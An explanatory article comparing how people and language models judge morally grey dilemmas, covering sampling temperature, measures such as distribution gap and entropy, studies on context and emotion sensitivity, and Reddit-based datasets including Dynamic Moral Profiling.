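# How humans and language models judge morally grey cases, and what the differences mean for using AI in consequential decisions

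## What makes a moral question grey, and how the answers of people and models are compared

Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. People increasingly rely on them for moral advice, as Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026) note in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, and researchers have begun comparing how people and models answer the same moral questions. The comparison is easier when people agree on the answer. Practically everybody agrees that a driver who sees a pedestrian crossing the street should slow down rather than accelerate and hit the pedestrian. But reasonable, well-meaning people disagree about whether a son should help his mother die if she is terminally ill, in constant pain and asks him to. Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023) put both cases to 28 language models in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*.

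A researcher can mark an answer to the pedestrian case right or wrong. Scherrer and colleagues asked three annotators to check each supposedly clear scenario and discarded those that the majority found ambiguous. The dying mother's request has no answer that a researcher can mark as right. A vote would show which answer is more popular, but the minority might still have the better argument. Here, a grey case is a moral question on which informed people disagree, or on which one person is torn. A verdict is the option chosen or the judgment given (acceptable or not), without the reasons for it.

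A conflict between duties does not make a case grey by itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* begins with Plato's example of a man who has borrowed a weapon from a friend who is no longer in his right mind. The man ought to return the weapon, but he also ought to protect people from harm. Most readers agree that protecting people takes priority, at least for now. In a grey case people don't agree, but there may still be a right answer. *Moral Dilemmas* points out that one obligation may prevail even when someone can't tell which, because the facts or the consequences are uncertain. Kant, Mill and Ross all assumed that an adequate moral theory would leave no genuine dilemmas. If they were right, grey cases have answers, but researchers still have no agreed list of those answers to mark responses against.

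Much of the research classifies verdicts as utilitarian or deontological, two terms from moral philosophy. A utilitarian judgment is based on which option has the best total consequences. In the mother's case, someone judging this way would weigh the pain that an earlier death would spare her against the grief, guilt or legal trouble that helping her might bring. A deontological judgment is based on a duty or prohibition, even when breaking it would have better consequences. A son who believes it is always wrong to help kill someone will refuse for that reason, even though refusing prolongs her suffering.

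### Disagreement between people and doubt within one person

When a survey splits 60 to 40, the respondents may all be sure of their answers, or nearly all of them may be unsure and many would answer differently next week. Jean-Paul Sartre described a student who was unsure in this way. The student's brother had died in the German offensive of 1940, and he wanted to go and fight, but his mother lived with him and he was her one consolation. A single round of questions can't show whether respondents are firmly divided or unsure like this student, so researchers need to ask the same people again.

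Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, repeatedly asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. In the larger of their two studies, 82 participants took part in up to ten sessions over two weeks, and six of the pairs appeared twice in every session, with the order shuffled. On one pair, the choices divided 53 to 47, yet participants gave their own more usual answer 86% of the time on average. If everyone had chosen at random, the group would also have split about evenly, but average individual consistency would have been only about 60%. Most of the division therefore came from people with fairly settled, opposed views, and a smaller part from people who wavered. On the pairs the researchers had designed to be uncontroversial, individual consistency was 99% or higher.

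Studies with larger samples or other dilemmas found similar figures. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) followed 404 people through three to five sessions of choosing which of two patients should get a kidney. They changed their answer to a repeated case 6% to 20% of the time, more often when each patient had some advantage over the other. *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* (Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2022) used sacrificial dilemmas, in which harming some people would save others, and asked the same participants three times, six to eight days apart. According to Boerstler and colleagues, between 8% and 20% of those participants switched their answer on whether the agent should make the sacrifice.

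Some of these switches may come from second thoughts and others from tiredness. Either way, they limit how closely anything can match one person's answers. In the 53-to-47 case, a model that always gave the average participant's usual answer would still fail to match that participant 14% of the time.

### How a language model produces a verdict

A model's answers can also vary when a question is repeated, but for a different reason. The model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Developers first train it on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, says in its documentation that models with only this training, called pretrained models, are not inherently good at answering questions or following instructions. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, helps turn the text predictor into a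 chatbot. Developers also commonly use human feedback. People rank two or more sample texts, and in Anthropic's description the training then encourages outputs similar to the ones ranked higher.

Suppose that a question ends with an instruction to reply only "A" or "B". The model computes a score for every token that could come next, and a formula converts the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

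Here zᵢ is the score of token i, and T is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is. The program then draws one token according to these probabilities. If A scores one point above B and every other token has negligible probability, the model answers A 73% of the time at a temperature of 1, 88% at 0.5 and 62% at 2. Near zero, the model almost always gives the higher-scoring answer, although Real Python, a programming tutorial site, warns that even a temperature of zero does not make the output fully repeatable.

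Because of this draw, one reply shows little about how the model would reply again. Researchers therefore use repeated sampling, which means sending the same prompt (the text the model receives) many times, each time in a fresh conversation, and counting the verdicts. Scherrer et al. and Russo et al. both did this at a temperature of 1. Many newer models allow no other temperature. AWS's page *Claude Fable 5*, about a model launched in June 2026, tells users to set the temperature to 1.0 or leave it unset. In the forum thread *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a developer quotes an error message that shows OpenAI enforcing the same value.

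Counting verdicts also requires a rule for reading them. Scherrer and colleagues treated "A" and "I would choose option A" as the same answer and left refusals out. If a model gave no usable answer to a particular wording of a question, they entered a probability of 0.5, so a model that always refused would look the same as one that was evenly divided. Shi and Scherrer (2024) explain in *Evaluating LLM Responses to Moral Scenarios* that a model counts as certain when it reliably picks the same option, however hesitant or confident its prose sounds.

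Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, give good reason not to treat a hundred samples from a model as a poll of a hundred people. They told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to produce one outcome per call so that A would come up 70% of the time and B 30%. It produced A in all 200 calls. When they asked it to describe the distribution in a single call, it gave 0.70 and 0.30. They also had GPT-4o answer public-opinion questions in the role of particular Americans, 50 times for each pairing of a role with a question. In 57% of the pairings, all 50 answers were identical. When they instead asked for the whole population's distribution of answers in a single request, the error relative to the real survey results was less than half as large.

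Chatbot training appears to make this worse. Jang and colleagues tested OLMo-2, whose developers released the model from every training stage, and measured how far its answers strayed from the requested distributions on a scale from 0 to 1. The distance was 0.24 for the pretrained model and rose at each later stage, reaching 0.44 at the last. Raising the temperature would not have fixed GPT-4o's answers on the more extreme tasks, where a 70/30 split would have needed a temperature of about 17 and the maximum was 2. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports a similar loss of variety in the later Olmo 3 models, and finds that its extent depends on both the training method and the data used at each stage. None of these tasks was a moral dilemma, but the results suggest that a model may give the same verdict a hundred times because of how it was trained, so the repetition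 is weak evidence that the question is easy.

### Whether a model "agrees with people"

Comparisons of people and models often use three measures. For a dilemma with two options, p is the share of people who choose the first option, and q is the share of the model's repeated answers that give that option.

Agreement with the majority asks whether the model's most frequent verdict is the one that most people gave. Over a set of dilemmas it is a simple proportion:

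majority agreement = (dilemmas on which the two verdicts coincide) / (all dilemmas)

The distribution gap is the absolute difference between the two shares, and this is the measure that Russo and colleagues use:

gap = |p − q|

The gap runs from 0, when the people and the model choose each option in the same proportions, to 1, when all the people choose one option and the model always chooses the other. For questions with more than two options, researchers add up the absolute differences over all the options and halve the sum. This is called the total variation distance, and it equals the gap when there are two options.

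Entropy describes how spread out one set of answers is, without comparing it to another:

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Entropy, measured in bits, is 0 when every answer is the same and 1 when answers split evenly between two options. Researchers calculate it the same way for people's answers and for a model's repeated answers. *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?* (2026), for example, calculates it for items that 100 people labelled.

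An invented example shows how much the measures can differ. Of 100 people, 60 would refuse the dying mother's request and 40 would help. A model given the question 100 times outputs "refuse" every time. This matches the majority's answer, so majority agreement is 100%. The distribution gap is |0.60 − 1.00| = 0.40. Entropy is 0.97 bits for the people's answers and 0 for the model's.

The model would agree with a person picked at random 60% of the time, since it always refuses and 60 of the 100 people would refuse. Two people picked at random would agree 52% of the time, because both refuse with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 and both help with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. The model thus agrees with people more often than they agree with one another, even though its answers don't reflect how divided they are. The table compares this model with three others that answer the same question differently.

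| Model's answers | Sides with the majority? | Distribution gap | Entropy (bits) | Agreement with a random person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always refuse | Yes | 0.40 | 0 | 60% |
| Refuse 60%, help 40% | Yes | 0 | 0.97 | 52% |
| Refuse 40%, help 60% | No | 0.20 | 0.97 | 48% |
| Always help | No | 0.60 | 0 | 40% |

A model that exactly copies the human split agrees with a random individual less often than one that always backs the majority. A model that leans towards helping, against the majority, has a smaller gap than the model that always refuses. The same data can therefore give several correct answers to whether a model agrees with people. The gap is the better measure for someone who wants a stand-in for an opinion survey, while someone who wants a single recommendation may care more about the majority. It is also debatable whether a lone adviser should resemble a crowd at all.

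If most of the questions are clear, a model can score well on every measure when averaged over all of them and still do badly on the grey ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) pooled the votes of nine models on a non-moral task, judging how one sentence relates to another, and compared them with the labels of 100 people. The average distance between the votes and the labels was 0.19 on the items where people agreed most and 0.35 where they agreed least. Nine votes make a coarse distribution, and chance accounts for part of that difference, but polling several models clearly did not reproduce the spread of human answers. To catch such failures, *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) separately scores whether a model's uncertainty rises on the items where people's does. A model could do well on that score and still get the proportions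 of answers wrong.

A gap of zero is also too strict a standard, because two groups of people rarely match exactly. Two random groups of 40, drawn from a population that splits 60/40, would differ by about 0.09 on average by chance. In *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* (2025), which compared labels for political speeches, the pooled models were at a distance of 0.49 from the human labellers, only slightly more than the 0.45 between groups of human labellers.

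People and models can differ in their verdicts, in how widely those verdicts spread, and in their reasons, but the measures above cover only the first two. One son may refuse to help his mother die because he thinks killing is forbidden, and another because he fears that other sick parents will feel pressed to ask, yet a survey would record the same answer for both. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) describes how people who label data may choose the same label but explain it differently. Models may differ from people in the same way. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) compared the considerations that people and models raised about the same dilemmas. The points that only people raised were more often about consequences, harm and benefit, while those that only models raised were more often about practical wisdom or framing. The comparison used the 100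 of 500 dilemmas in which people-only points seemed most concentrated, so it is better evidence of the kind of difference than of its usual size.

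## How people and models react when the circumstances of a dilemma change

The dying mother's request and the pedestrian at the crossing both come from MoralChoice, a 2023 survey of language models by Scherrer and colleagues. It contains 680 scenarios meant to be grey and 687 meant to be clear. The researchers built them around ten everyday moral rules from the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as "do not kill" and "do not deceive". In the grey scenarios, there is a reason against each option.

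Models sometimes change their answer when only the format of the question changes, so Scherrer and colleagues asked each question in three ways. The first asked the model to reply with A or B, the second to repeat its preferred option word for word, and the third to say yes or no to whether it preferred one option to the other. The researchers also swapped the order of the options, which made six forms, and averaged the answers.

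Most of the 2023 models were uncertain in the grey scenarios, and their verdicts varied. A few had clear preferences, and some large proprietary models shared them. Agreement was especially strong among OpenAI's GPT-4, two early Claude models and Google's PaLM 2.

Newer models give more decisive verdicts than older ones. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) tested 22 models on 302 of the grey scenarios in November 2025. The models ranged from Meta's Llama 2, the oldest, to recent ones such as OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, and included models from Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Nineteen of the 22 leaned towards the option that keeps the moral rule, and newer models from most of the companies leaned further that way than older ones. GPT-5.1 tended to give nearly the same verdict each time it was tested on a given scenario.

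### Adding consequences, suffering or a family tie

Sauter and Schirmer mainly wanted to know whether these verdicts would hold when the circumstances changed. Each of their changes gives the reader something new to weigh, unlike a rewording that leaves the facts alone. GPT-4o drafted the new versions, and the researchers reviewed them by hand.

In one scenario, a criminal gang is holding hostages at an unknown location, and the only way to save them is to kill the gang's leader. In every version, the choice is between killing the leader and refusing.

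- The consequences version adds that killing the leader could prevent innocent deaths and further crimes by the gang.
- The emotional version adds the hostages' terrified screams and pleas for help, heard on a recording.
- The relationship version replaces the hostages with "your family".

The researchers then measured how much more often a model chose to break the rule:

preference shift = p(break the rule | changed scenario) − p(break the rule | original scenario)

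They sampled each version 60 times, ten for each of the six question forms. If a model chooses to kill the leader in 18 of 60 answers to the original and in 27 of 60 when the hostages are family, the shift is 0.45 − 0.30 = 0.15, or 15 percentage points. A negative shift means the change made the model keep the rule more often.

For comparison, 132 people answered 20 of the scenarios. Each person saw only one version of a scenario, so nobody could compare the hostages with the family and adjust their answers to look consistent. The human shift is therefore a difference between groups of people. The table gives average shifts in percentage points.

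| | Consequences | Emotion | Relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 8.3 | 10.5 | 12.2 |
| Open models | 11.1 | 5.8 | 4.8 |
| Proprietary models | 9.1 | 7.7 | 6.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 5.3 | 3.7 | 4.7 |

All three changes made both people and models more willing to break the rule. Relationships had the largest effect on people, while consequences had the largest effect on most models. But a larger survey could easily reverse the order of these effects among people, since the 95% confidence intervals are 5 to 19 points for relationships and 4 to 13 for consequences. The averages for people and models also come from different sets of scenarios. Most of the participants were European and under 35, and they were instructed to go with their gut feeling. Sauter and Schirmer suggest that this may have favoured emotion and family ties over calculating consequences.

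Sauter and Schirmer meant the consequences version to keep the outcomes fixed and only make the benefits explicit, but preventing "further crimes by the gang" is arguably a new benefit. Someone who weighs consequences has a good reason to change their judgement when they read it. The screams add much less, since any reader could guess that hostages are frightened.

How firmly a model kept to the rules at first made little difference to how far its answers shifted. An average shift of ten points could mean that a model became slightly more willing to break the rule in every scenario, or that it completely reversed its verdict in one scenario out of ten. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1 were usually decisive about the original scenarios but often reversed their verdicts when consequences or emotion were added. In a scenario about banning a controversial user from a social media platform, some models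 switched from never choosing the rule-breaking option to always choosing it once the text spelled out the harm it would prevent, while people's answers shifted only moderately.

In other cases, the change in circumstances shifted people's judgments much more than the models'. When the text stressed a dying patient's agony, people became more willing to assist the death, but most models did not, which Sauter and Schirmer think is likely due to safety training. In scenarios involving orders, such as a military command to stand down while civilians are in danger, the added details also changed people's judgments a great deal but hardly affected the models'.

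A model that resembles people on the original scenarios may still react differently when the scenarios change. Across the 20 scenarios, GPT-5.1's average distribution gap from people was 0.41, and its shifts were almost uncorrelated with theirs. OpenHermes, a small model built on one of Mistral's, agreed with people's leanings on only 35% of the original scenarios, but it tracked their reactions to added emotion better than any other model. These comparisons are noisy because, if the versions were spread evenly, only about 33 people answered each one, and chance alone would typically move the human shift on a single scenario by about 12 points.

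Most of the tests ran with the models' step-by-step reasoning switched off. Sauter and Schirmer repeated them with reasoning on for GPT-5.1 and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. The shifts changed by at most 1.5 points, except that Qwen's response to consequences fell from 17.5 points to 11.6.

Developers can also adjust how strongly a model reacts. Sauter and Schirmer ran the original and changed scenarios through the small model Llama 3.1 8B and recorded its activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text. They averaged the differences in activations between the original and changed versions, giving more weight to scenarios where the model's verdict had moved more. Adding this average to the activations made the model react more strongly to the changes, and subtracting it cancelled or even reversed the reaction. The adjustment lowered scores on tests of general ability by 1 to 3 percentage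 points.

### Why a high correlation can mislead

Before these experiments, some results had suggested that models judge very much as people do. In 2023 the psychologist Danica Dillion and colleagues compared GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 published moral scenarios with people's average ratings and found a correlation of 0.95. Correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures whether two sets of ratings rise and fall together, but not how far apart they are. If people rate three acts −2, 0 and 2 and a model rates them −4, 0 and 4, the correlation is 1, even though the model's first and last ratings are two points more extreme than people's.

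Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that Matthew Grizzard and colleagues compared predictions from GPT-4o and an older OpenAI model with the average ratings of 940 people. The predictions correlated highly with the human ratings but differed clearly from them in 52 of the 60 situations.

The choice of scenarios can also push the correlation up. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, took 30 of the 464 scenarios and had people rate them from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical). On average, people rated 16 of the acts good and 14 bad, all about two points or more from the neutral midpoint. A rule that gave every good act one score and every bad act another would correlate with those averages at 0.99. The models' ratings correlated with them at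 0.97 to 0.99. These ratings evidently separated good acts, such as rescuing a kitten, from bad ones, such as shaking a baby, but none of the 30 scenarios was a grey case.

Another problem with published scenarios is that a model's training data may include them or very similar text. Schröder and colleagues therefore changed a few words in each scenario so that it looked almost the same but meant something different. For example, a campaign to release wrongfully convicted prisoners became one to release rightfully convicted prisoners. Their 374 American participants each rated either the originals or the altered versions. The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 70B and Centaur, a version of that Llama model fine-tuned on about 10 million human responses from psychology experiments.

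People's average rating of the prisoner campaign fell from 2.6 to −1.35, while GPT-4o mini's barely changed, from 3.86 to 3.81. Across all 30 scenarios, the alterations changed people's ratings by 2.2 points on average, GPT-4o mini's by 0.42 and Centaur's by 1.25. The correlation with people's ratings fell to 0.53 for GPT-4o mini, 0.61 for Centaur and 0.64 for Llama, so training on human responses had not helped Centaur here.

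The fall in correlation probably overstates the problem. On 28 of the 30 altered scenarios, people's average rating lay between −2 and 2. With the ratings so close together, modest errors lower the correlation much more than they did when every act was clearly good or bad. Some of the altered scenarios were also peculiar, such as one in which a person closes the elevator door before an elderly mosquito can get in.

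Dillion, Liu and colleagues (2026) wrote *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments* partly in reply to this criticism. They argue that nobody can meaningfully rate the morality of a scenario that makes little sense. They wrote 72 new variations of published scenarios, changing details such as the harm done and whether the person intended it. They then asked 727 Americans for ratings and tested four models, including GPT-5 and Qwen3-32B. The models matched people's ratings more closely on scenarios that people found clear, and they could predict which ones people would find confusing.

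That explanation fits the mosquito case better than the prisoner case. Schröder and colleagues had warned both people and models that some of the behaviour would seem bizarre, and the difference between "wrongfully" and "rightfully" is clear. GPT-4o mini missed a change that a careful reader would notice, but it is a small model from 2024, and current models may not make the same mistake. Of the four models in the study, Llama and Centaur reacted more to the altered wording than the two GPT models did, and their ratings stayed closer to people's.

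### The feelings of the person asking

Models can be swayed by the feelings of the person asking for advice, as well as by the screams of the people in danger in the hostage scenario. Saim and Jiang (2026) tested this in *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, using 4,678 contested situations from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. GPT-5.1 rewrote each situation twice, adding a positive emotion in one version and a negative emotion in the other, without giving a reason for either. "Completely cutting my teenage daughter from the internet" became something the parent did "feeling relief" in one version and "feeling sadness" in the other. Seven models then rated each version from 1 (a clear moral violation) to 7 (entirely acceptable or praiseworthy).

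Positive emotions generally raised the ratings and negative ones lowered them. Qwen3-8B's ratings changed most, rising by 1.21 points with positive emotions and falling by 1.15 with negative ones. The ratings from GPT-5.1 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash changed much less, and Gemini's fell slightly when the emotion was positive. Saim and Jiang also tested sets of claims about what a person deserves, in which small changes make a claim reasonable or unreasonable. For example, it is reasonable to expect a boyfriend to pay for dinner because it is an anniversary, but not because one has cheated on him. Adding emotion reversed the order of the reasonable and unreasonable claims in up to 20% of cases, depending on the model.

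Some of these shifts are defensible. Remorse raised the models' ratings even though it is a negative emotion. A person who feels remorse recognises that the act may be wrong, and many people would judge them less harshly for it. It is harder to see why joy should make it more acceptable to buy a puppy from a breeder instead of adopting one from a shelter.

People's ratings tended to move in the opposite direction from the models'. But Saim and Jiang had only four human raters, far too few to establish how people in general respond to a narrator's feelings, so the study is much better evidence that some models are easily swayed than that people are not.

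### Advice based on part of the story

Anyone who describes a dilemma to a chatbot chooses what to include. A son asking about his dying mother might write at length about her pain and leave out that she asked for help to die once, after a bad night, and has not mentioned it since. A friend who knew the family might ask whether she still wanted to die. The experiments can't show whether a model would ask, because the models had to give a verdict after a single message. Sauter and Schirmer say their test leaves out parts of real moral decisions, including requests for clarification.

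A model's confidence is a poor guide to when its verdict needs checking. Dillion and colleagues found that models predicted fairly well how much people's ratings of a scenario would vary, but were bad at estimating how far their own ratings were from people's.

A user can run a small version of these experiments. The son could describe the situation again in a fresh conversation, without the most vivid details, from his sister's point of view, or with the fact he left out. He has reason to distrust the advice if it changes when only the tone has changed, and equal reason if it stays the same after he adds that his mother has changed her mind.

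## Everyday conflicts judged by Reddit users and by models

The hostage and prisoner scenarios are only a few sentences long, but people who want advice usually describe longer and messier conflicts of their own. Many do so on Reddit, in a forum called "Am I the Asshole?". Yudkin, Goodwin and colleagues (2025), in *A large-scale investigation of everyday moral dilemmas*, collected 369,161 posts and 11 million comments from the forum. The dilemmas most often concerned relational obligations, or what people owe to family, friends or partners.

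Commenters use one of five labels to blame the poster, the other party, everyone or no one, or to ask for more information. Most also give reasons. The forum offers many verdicts on the same real conflict. Other researchers have reused its dilemmas to test whether models prefer inaction.

### How forum posts became a test for models

Russo and colleagues built their Moral Dilemma Dataset from 22,451 posts that appeared between July and December 2024 and 684,360 direct replies. They kept only the verdicts that blamed the poster or the other party, which made up 98.6% of the total. They labelled verdicts against the poster "unacceptable" and verdicts against the other party "acceptable". They also kept the full split of verdicts on each post, whereas earlier studies had often kept only the most popular one.

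They had two reasons not to show models the posts as written. Models train on large amounts of Reddit text, so they might repeat the forum's habits without weighing the case. Models also tend to side with whoever is telling the story. On the original posts, the models' verdicts were close to the commenters' when more than 90% of commenters backed the poster, but much further from them when more than 90% blamed the poster. The KL divergence between the models' and commenters' verdicts, which is 0 when the two distributions are identical, was 0.12 for the first group of posts and above 0.35 for the second.

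The researchers therefore had GPT-4o mini retell every post without the forum's phrases and format. They then asked the model three times whether each retelling still resembled a post from the forum, and discarded any that it flagged even once. Only 7.2% remained, which left 1,618 dilemmas with 51,776 human judgments, an average of 32 each. The divergence was now 0.12 where commenters backed the poster and 0.14 where they blamed the poster, so the retelling seems to have removed most of the favouritism.

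It may have removed other things too. Russo and colleagues gave 100 people either original or retold dilemmas and asked multiple-choice questions about who was telling the story, what the conflict was about and which act was in dispute. Between 86% and 92% of the answers about the retold versions matched the most common answer about the originals. These questions would detect a changed plot, but not a change that made the narrator seem kinder or more selfish.

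A retelling can also make it unclear whose behaviour is being judged. In one retelling, a 20-year-old supervisor files a disciplinary report against her 16-year-old sister, a new cashier at the same store, over a rule about receipts that the cashier didn't know. The models had to say whether "the main actor", a phrase that could refer to either sister, behaved acceptably. The commenters had seen the original post and knew whom they were judging.

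### Where the models matched the commenters

Russo and colleagues tested ten models released in 2024 or early 2025, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral, Alibaba and Databricks. Each model judged each dilemma as many times as there were human judgments. The OpenAI models came closest to the commenters, with an average distribution gap of about 0.25. The better Claude models had a gap of about 0.29, and the models from the other companies ranged from 0.31 to 0.34. A panel that drew each answer from a randomly chosen model had a gap of 0.22, slightly smaller than that of any single model.

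One possible explanation was that the forum's users are unusual, so the researchers told a model to answer as a Reddit user of a particular age and gender, drawn from what the forum's users said about themselves. In another version, they inferred age, gender and political leaning from the other forums where the commenters were active. The two versions had gaps of 0.29 and 0.27, no better than those of the plain OpenAI models.

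When at least 90% of commenters gave the same verdict, the models agreed with them closely. When commenters split almost evenly, the gap between models and commenters rose to about 0.34 for the GPT models and 0.3 for the panel. Even the best models often gave one verdict nearly every time. Russo and colleagues wrote in their preprint that this verdict was usually "acceptable", but they left the remark out of the published paper.

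The two versions also differ on the commenters' verdicts. In the published paper, 63% of the comments blamed the poster and 27% did not, while the preprint reverses these figures. They add up to only 90%, although the researchers had kept only two labels. The preprint's order fits the forum better, since posters there usually get a favourable verdict. If the preprint is right, models that default to "acceptable" lean the same way as the forum as a whole.

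The dataset contains about 324 dilemmas at each of five levels of agreement, from nearly even splits to near unanimity. For comparison, a program that always gave the majority's verdict would have a gap on each dilemma equal to the minority's share. That gap would be about 0.05 where almost everyone agrees, 0.45 where people are almost evenly divided, and 0.25 on average. The best single models did about as well overall. A program that tossed a coin every time would also average about 0.25, but it would do best on the divided dilemmas and worst on the clear ones.

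So the fall in alignment as people disagree more is largely to be expected of any decisive judge. A single commenter who answered the same question 32 times would probably show the same fall, since most people stick to their views. The result is weak evidence that models understand hard cases less well than easy ones, but it does show that asking a model repeatedly about real moral conflicts is a poor substitute for polling people.

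### The values behind the verdicts

Commenters and models also explained their verdicts, and Russo and colleagues compared the values they appealed to. A language model picked out 3,783 different value expressions, such as "emotional well-being of your brother". The researchers grouped similar expressions by computer, and five people then corrected the groups. This produced 60 values, including autonomy, loyalty, privacy and punctuality.

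The models and the commenters shared nine of their ten most common values. But the ten most common values made up 81.6% of the models' mentions and 35.2% of the commenters'. Autonomy alone accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions, compared with 5.5% of the commenters'. Inclusivity, convenience and communication were among the values models neglected most. The commenters drew on a wider range of values than the models did, and this difference was largest on the dilemmas that divided people.

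Some of this difference comes from comparing many people, who have different upbringings and ways of writing, with repeated answers from a few models. The instructions may also matter, because the researchers asked the models for a "concise explanation". In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, three leading models instead listed the points that a good analysis of a dilemma should cover. Their lists contained 84% to 89% of the points that philosophers had written down for the same cases, while their ordinary answers scored only 68% to 72% against those points. A long list will cover more than a short answer, but the result suggests that models can recognise many considerations that they leave out of their advice.

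### Dynamic Moral Profiling

Russo and colleagues tried to restore the neglected values with a method they call Dynamic Moral Profiling, which changes the prompt but not the model.

1. Count how often each of the 60 values appears in all the commenters' explanations. These overall shares are called G₀.
2. For each topic, such as family or work, produce a topic-specific version of the shares, Gₜ.
3. For each dilemma, draw as many value profiles from its topic's shares as there were human judgments. A profile might contain three values, with weights that add up to 1.
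4. Give the model one profile at a time, and tell it to judge the dilemma entirely according to that profile.
5. Count the verdicts and compare them with the commenters' verdicts.

The second step uses a Dirichlet distribution, which is a way of drawing random sets of shares that add up to 1:

Gₜ ~ Dirichlet(α G₀)

The number α controls how far each topic's mix of values can depart from the overall shares, with a larger α allowing less variation. Russo and colleagues set α to 10.

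One of the forum's posters refused to help pay for a brother's graduate school. The poster could afford to help but had two children to think of. A profile weighted towards family and compassion might lead the model to call the refusal unacceptable, while one weighted towards parental responsibility and autonomy might lead it to accept the refusal. Neither profile contains information about how commenters voted on this post.

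The method reduced the average gap from the panel's 0.22 to 0.08, which Russo and colleagues report as a 64.3% improvement. On the most divided dilemmas, the gap fell from 0.31 to 0.05. The ten most common values made up 51.3% of the models' mentions, down from 81.6%. The researchers also tried profiles based on moral foundations theory, which sorts moral concerns into six broad types such as care, fairness and loyalty. Those profiles brought no improvement, so not every list of values helps when added to the prompt.

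The improvement on new cases is probably smaller. The gap of 0.08 depends on the choice of α, and the other four settings the researchers tried gave gaps between 0.12 and 0.18. On 300 further dilemmas that they hadn't used to build the list of values, the method reduced the gap from 0.24 to 0.11, an improvement of 54%.

The figure of 0.05 for the most divided dilemmas is also oddly low. Even if a model's underlying odds exactly matched the commenters' split, chance alone would put a set of 32 answers about 0.07 away from that split on average. A method that draws its profiles independently shouldn't be able to get closer than that.

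### Better judgment or better imitation?

The reported improvement is only in how closely the models' answers match the commenters'. If 60% of commenters accept the refusal to pay for the brother's studies, a model can close the gap by accepting it 60% of the time, without understanding the brother or the children any better. Anyone who asks it once still gets a single verdict that depends on which profile the program randomly drew, and the poster might reasonably object to that.

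Very simple systems can also predict such splits well. *Fine-Tuning Language Models for Ethical Ambiguity* describes how researchers further trained three small language models on human verdicts from Scruples, a collection of dilemmas based on the same forum. Afterwards, one of them predicted the verdicts about as well as GPT-4o. BERT and RoBERTa, two older text classifiers, still did better than the fine-tuned models on one of the two main measures, even though they can't hold a conversation or give advice.

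The profiles may still improve a model's advice, because having to address child welfare or loyalty may bring considerations into its answer that it would otherwise have missed. Russo and colleagues came closest to testing this with a variant that merges several profiles into a single answer. *VALUEFLOW* (2026) calls this aim Overton pluralism, which means presenting the full range of reasonable answers, and distinguishes it from distributional pluralism, which means matching how often a population gives each answer.

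One hundred people each compared ordinary answers with merged ones on five dilemmas. They rated the merged answers higher for reflecting several perspectives (4.46 against 4.11 on a seven-point scale). Ratings for usefulness were almost the same (5.02 and 4.92). Participants preferred the merged answer in 51.6% of comparisons, or about 258 of 500. Russo and colleagues report this preference as statistically significant, but chance could easily produce a margin that small.

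On this evidence, the 64.3% reflects better imitation of the forum. We don't yet know whether the method also improves judgment. To test that, a study would have to measure something other than agreement with the forum, such as whether people who read the answers noticed a consideration they later thought important.

### The choice of model can decide the verdict

Models also differ from one another in how they judge. In *Normative Evaluation of Large Language Models with Everyday Moral Dilemmas*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) gave seven models 10,826 posts from the same forum, written between October 2022 and March 2023. The models saw the posts in their original form and could use all five labels. Reddit's verdict was the label in the highest-scoring comment. The table shows the share of posts that received each verdict.

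| | Other party at fault | Poster at fault | Everyone, no one or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 76% | 17% | 7% |
| GPT-4 | 75% | 13% | 12% |
| GPT-3.5 | 55% | 31% | 13% |
| Claude Haiku | 87% | 8% | 5% |
| PaLM 2 | 88% | 7% | 5% |
| Gemma 7B | 61% | 15% | 24% |
| Mistral 7B | 8% | 6% | 86% |
| Llama 2 7B | 1% | 79% | 20% |

Llama 2 blamed almost four posters in five, while Claude Haiku blamed fewer than one in ten. Mistral's model apparently took the forum's name too literally and judged whether anyone deserved to be called an asshole, whereas forum users use the word to mean the person at fault.

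GPT-4's totals were close to Reddit's, but the two agreed only weakly on individual posts. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.34, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. GPT-4's own judgments were much more consistent across repeated runs, with an alpha of 0.85. Most of the disagreement between models therefore came from stable differences between them, though Llama 2 and Gemma were much less consistent.

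In one post, the writer's sister had social anxiety and was too embarrassed to ask a shop assistant for an emergency contraceptive. She asked the writer to buy it, and the writer told her to do it herself. The seven models gave four different verdicts. Most of the models weighed the sister's anxiety against her need to become more independent. The top Reddit comment said that an unwanted pregnancy was a terrible occasion for a lesson in confidence. Sachdeva and van Nuenen picked this post because the verdicts varied widely, so it isn't typical. The models' answers still show that a tidy argument can miss the most urgent fact, which here was the risk of an unwanted pregnancy.

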